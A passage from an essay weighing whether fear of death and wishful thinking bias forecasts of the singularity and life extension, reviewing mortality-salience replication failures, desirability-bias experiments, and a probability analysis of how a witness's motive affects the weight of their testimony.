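The mortality salience experiments on life extension are based on the assumption that reminders of death reliably change people's attitudes, which long seemed well supported. Treger and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis of 277 experiments with an average correlation of 0.35, so people who had thought about death differed from the control group by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect for social psychology.

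*Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, describes an attempt to repeat a classic 1994 experiment. In the original, Americans who had written about their own death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. Twenty-one American laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 2,200 people. About half designed their own version from the published article, while the others followed instructions that Klein's team had worked out with several of the original researchers. The project tested whether expert advice makes replication more successful, but neither group found the effect. The overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

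Pyszczynski and two other psychologists, Armand Chatard and Gilad Hirschberger, replied that Klein's team had not followed its own published plan. They read the plan as requiring at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. When they analysed only the laboratories that met this requirement, they found a significant effect.

Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then analysed the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include. They compared how well two hypotheses predicted the results, one with no effect anywhere and one with the same positive effect in every laboratory. The ratio between the two is called a Bayes factor. In the table, a ratio above 1 favours "no effect" and one below 1 favours an effect.

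| Whose rules | Participants | Laboratories | Estimated effect | Ratio in favour of no effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Klein's team | 1,544 | 17 | 0.02 | 5.4 |
| Chatard's team | 699 | 7 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| Chatard's team, only participants who identified strongly as American | 225 | 7 | 0.18 | 0.8 |
| Hoogeveen's team | 2,211 | 21 | 0.01 | 10.3 |

The strictest selection gives the largest estimate, but it uses only about a tenth of the participants, too few to show much. In 43 of the 45 selections, the evidence favoured no effect, and in the other two it only slightly favoured an effect. Chatard and colleagues may well be right about the plan, but following it leaves little evidence either way.

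Another objection is that the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election. At least one of the original researchers said beforehand that they would not run the study then. Klein and colleagues accept that political conditions might matter, and that their failure to find the effect doesn't prove it isn't real. But if an election can suppress the effect, the effect can't do much to explain a hope that futurists have held for decades.

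Treger and colleagues also failed to find the effect in five studies meant to build on it rather than test it. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more failures, with 101 people in Norway and 784 in the United States.

The theory's claim that writing about death brings death-related thoughts to mind has held up better. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, found this effect across 22 laboratories and 3,447 people. The effect was stronger without a delay, which is a problem for the theory because its experiments usually include one. It is much less certain that writing about death also changes people's opinions.

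The published literature can't settle this, because researchers and journals have tended to publish the successes. *Managing the terror of publication bias*, a preregistered analysis of 860 published studies, suggests that some of the effects are real. It checked whether the significant results clustered at very small p-values, as they tend to when effects are real but not when results are significant only by luck. A new literature review with the same main title appeared in 2025. *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a hostile commentary from Replication Index, calls that review a possible "nail in the coffin" for the theory.

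Most of this evidence is consistent with a few real effects among many exaggerated ones. The life-extension result may be one of the real ones, but it appeared in a subgroup, and no large preregistered project seems to have repeated it. Critics' claim that fear of death drives support for these technologies is plausible, but there is little experimental evidence for it.

### Whether wanting something makes it seem likelier

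Outside the laboratory, people who want an outcome usually also expect it. Most voters expect their own candidate to win. This doesn't show that the wish causes the expectation, because people may also be drawn to a candidate who looks likely to win, and supporters spend time with one another and hear the same news. To test whether wanting an outcome makes people expect it, experimenters choose one that people have no reason to care about and pay them if it happens.

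The classic experiment on wishful belief, from the early 1950s, uses a deck of cards. The experimenter shows the participant how many cards are marked, explains that drawing a marked card will win or lose points, and asks for a prediction of the next card. People predict a marked card more often when it would win points. In 2007 the psychologists Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the experiments on this "desirability bias". They found that the effect was strong with marked cards but hard to find almost anywhere else, especially when people had to estimate a probability.

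Windschitl and three colleagues argued in 2010 that people often judge the odds realistically, but guess the result they want when they have to turn those odds into a single guess. Someone who knows that half the cards in a deck are marked has no better reason to predict a marked card than an unmarked one, so they may predict whichever they want.

If that is right, the single dates that futurists put in books would be more open to wishful thinking than the probabilities that researchers give in surveys. Suppose someone thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2030 to 2060, which makes their median date 2045. Asked to name one year, they could say 2035 out of hope without changing their view of the odds.

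Some experiments without cards have also found effects, though desire isn't always the cause. In 2008 Maya Bar-Hillel and two colleagues reported that people thought a football team was more likely to win a World Cup match if its victory would earn them money. But drawing attention to a team without offering money had a similar effect, so the payment may have worked mainly by making people think about that team.

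Wishful thinking does seem to persist in some realistic settings. In a 2011 study, Cade Massey and two colleagues asked fans of American football to predict games throughout a season. The fans remained too optimistic about their favourite teams even though they saw the results every week and could earn money for accurate predictions. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Ben Tappin and two colleagues showed Americans new polling evidence. People changed their forecasts more when the evidence pointed to the result they wanted, even if it contradicted what they had expected.

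The football study is the more worrying one for singularity forecasts, because the fans knew the subject well and got feedback every week, while someone who predicts a date twenty years ahead gets almost none. But people who forecast AI have public measurements and rivals who will argue with them, and nobody knows how far this corrects for wishful thinking.

Nobody seems to have run these experiments on people who forecast the singularity. The participants have been students, library visitors, sports fans and paid online survey respondents. The nearest thing to a test of whether fear of death changes a forecast is a University of Alberta thesis by Andy Scott. After a reminder of death, Americans who identified strongly with their country predicted that the United States would last longer. In Scott's second study, this happened only among people with little belief in literal immortality.

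If the critics are right, people who don't believe in an afterlife should make more comforting forecasts after thinking about death, as they did here. But the forecast was about how long a country would last, and the result relies on the same disputed procedure. An equivalent test for the singularity would remind AI researchers and futurists of death, then ask when they expect human-level AI and a cure for ageing. If the critics are right, they should give earlier dates than a control group. For now, the closest evidence on real forecasters is the near-zero correlation between their ages and how long they expect to wait for AI, which doesn't support the critics' charge.

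### The genetic fallacy and what a motive does prove

Suppose such an experiment showed that fear of death makes forecasters predict the singularity ten years earlier. That would show their dates were biased, but it would not show that the singularity wasn't coming. Judging a claim false because of where the belief in it came from is called the genetic fallacy.

Sigmund Freud thought religion came from wishes. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927) he called a belief an illusion when a wish played a large part in producing it, but he added that illusions need not be false. He gave the example of a middle-class girl who imagines that a prince will come and marry her, which he said was possible and had happened in a few cases.

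A motive can still matter, because people often believe things on somebody else's word. If 200 of 1,000 claims are true and 800 are false, each claim has a 20% chance of being true before anyone gives an opinion on it. An unbiased witness who says yes to 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones will say yes to 160 of each. A yes from this witness therefore raises the chance that a claim is true to 50%.

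A completely wishful witness says yes 95% of the time whether the claim is true or not. The witness therefore says yes to 190 true claims and 760 false ones, so 20% of the 950 are true, the same share as before the witness answered. The table also includes a partly wishful witness and a reluctant one who would prefer the claim to be false.

| Witness | Says yes if the claim is true | Says yes if it is false | Chance of truth after a yes | Chance of truth after a no |
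| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Completely wishful | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Partly wishful | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Reluctant | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |

A motive can therefore make testimony worthless as evidence, but it can't show that the claim is false. Someone who moved from 20% to 50% on the witness's word should return to 20% on learning that the witness would have said yes regardless. A yes should lower the estimate below 20% only if the witness says yes more often when the claim is false than when it is true, and a wish alone doesn't make anyone do that. The estimate also stays at 20% if a hundred completely wishful witnesses all say yes.

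Real forecasters are more likely to be partly wishful than completely wishful. Their optimism is then weak evidence, but a pessimistic forecast from them is strong evidence because they would so rarely make one. If Kurzweil announced that he no longer expected to see ageing defeated, that should lower people's expectations more than another sceptical article would. A forecaster's graded record is also a better guide to which row of the table applies than guesses about the forecaster's fears.

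All this applies when we take someone's word for a claim, but much of the case for the singularity doesn't require that. Chip prices and METR's time horizons are the same whoever quotes them, and Good's argument about self-improving machines would be no weaker if he had been terrified of dying. The danger is that an author who wants the 2045 date to be right may present every trend that points towards it and never look for trends that don't, so readers have reason to search for the missing evidence themselves.

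### Forecasters who dread it and sceptics who don't want it

The same reasoning applies to people who expect superhuman AI and fear it. If they really would prefer to be wrong, they are reluctant witnesses, and in the table a yes from a reluctant witness raises the chance from 20% to 67%. Courts similarly give extra weight to statements people make against their own interests.

But a forecaster isn't always reluctant to believe a frightening forecast, because another source of comfort can make it easier to accept. PsyPost describes experiments by Lifshin and colleagues in which people who believed strongly in an immortal soul were more willing to accept predictions that the world would end. In the last experiment, which had 74 participants, the effect remained even when the predicted end was 50 to 200 years away, too late to kill the participants' own families.

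Sceptics may also believe what comforts them. In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Alan Turing discussed nine objections. One, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, was that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so people should hope and believe that such machines are impossible. Turing thought that few people would say this so openly but that most who considered the question felt it. He expected the feeling to be strong in intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought the argument was not substantial enough to need refuting and suggested consolation instead.

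A no from a critic who would say no 95% of the time, whether or not the singularity was coming, also leaves the chance at 20%. If terror management theory is right, it applies to critics as much as to believers. A reminder of death should make people defend whatever view of the world they already hold, including the view that life has meaning because it ends.

The 2023 survey about uploading gives some idea of who might have such a comfort. The people who judged the scientist most harshly tended to expect an afterlife or feel that their lives already mattered. They may have had less need of what he wanted, or more to lose if he succeeded. Their doubts about whether the uploaded man is the same man, or whether an endless life would be worth having, still need an answer, as Kurzweil's forecasts do.
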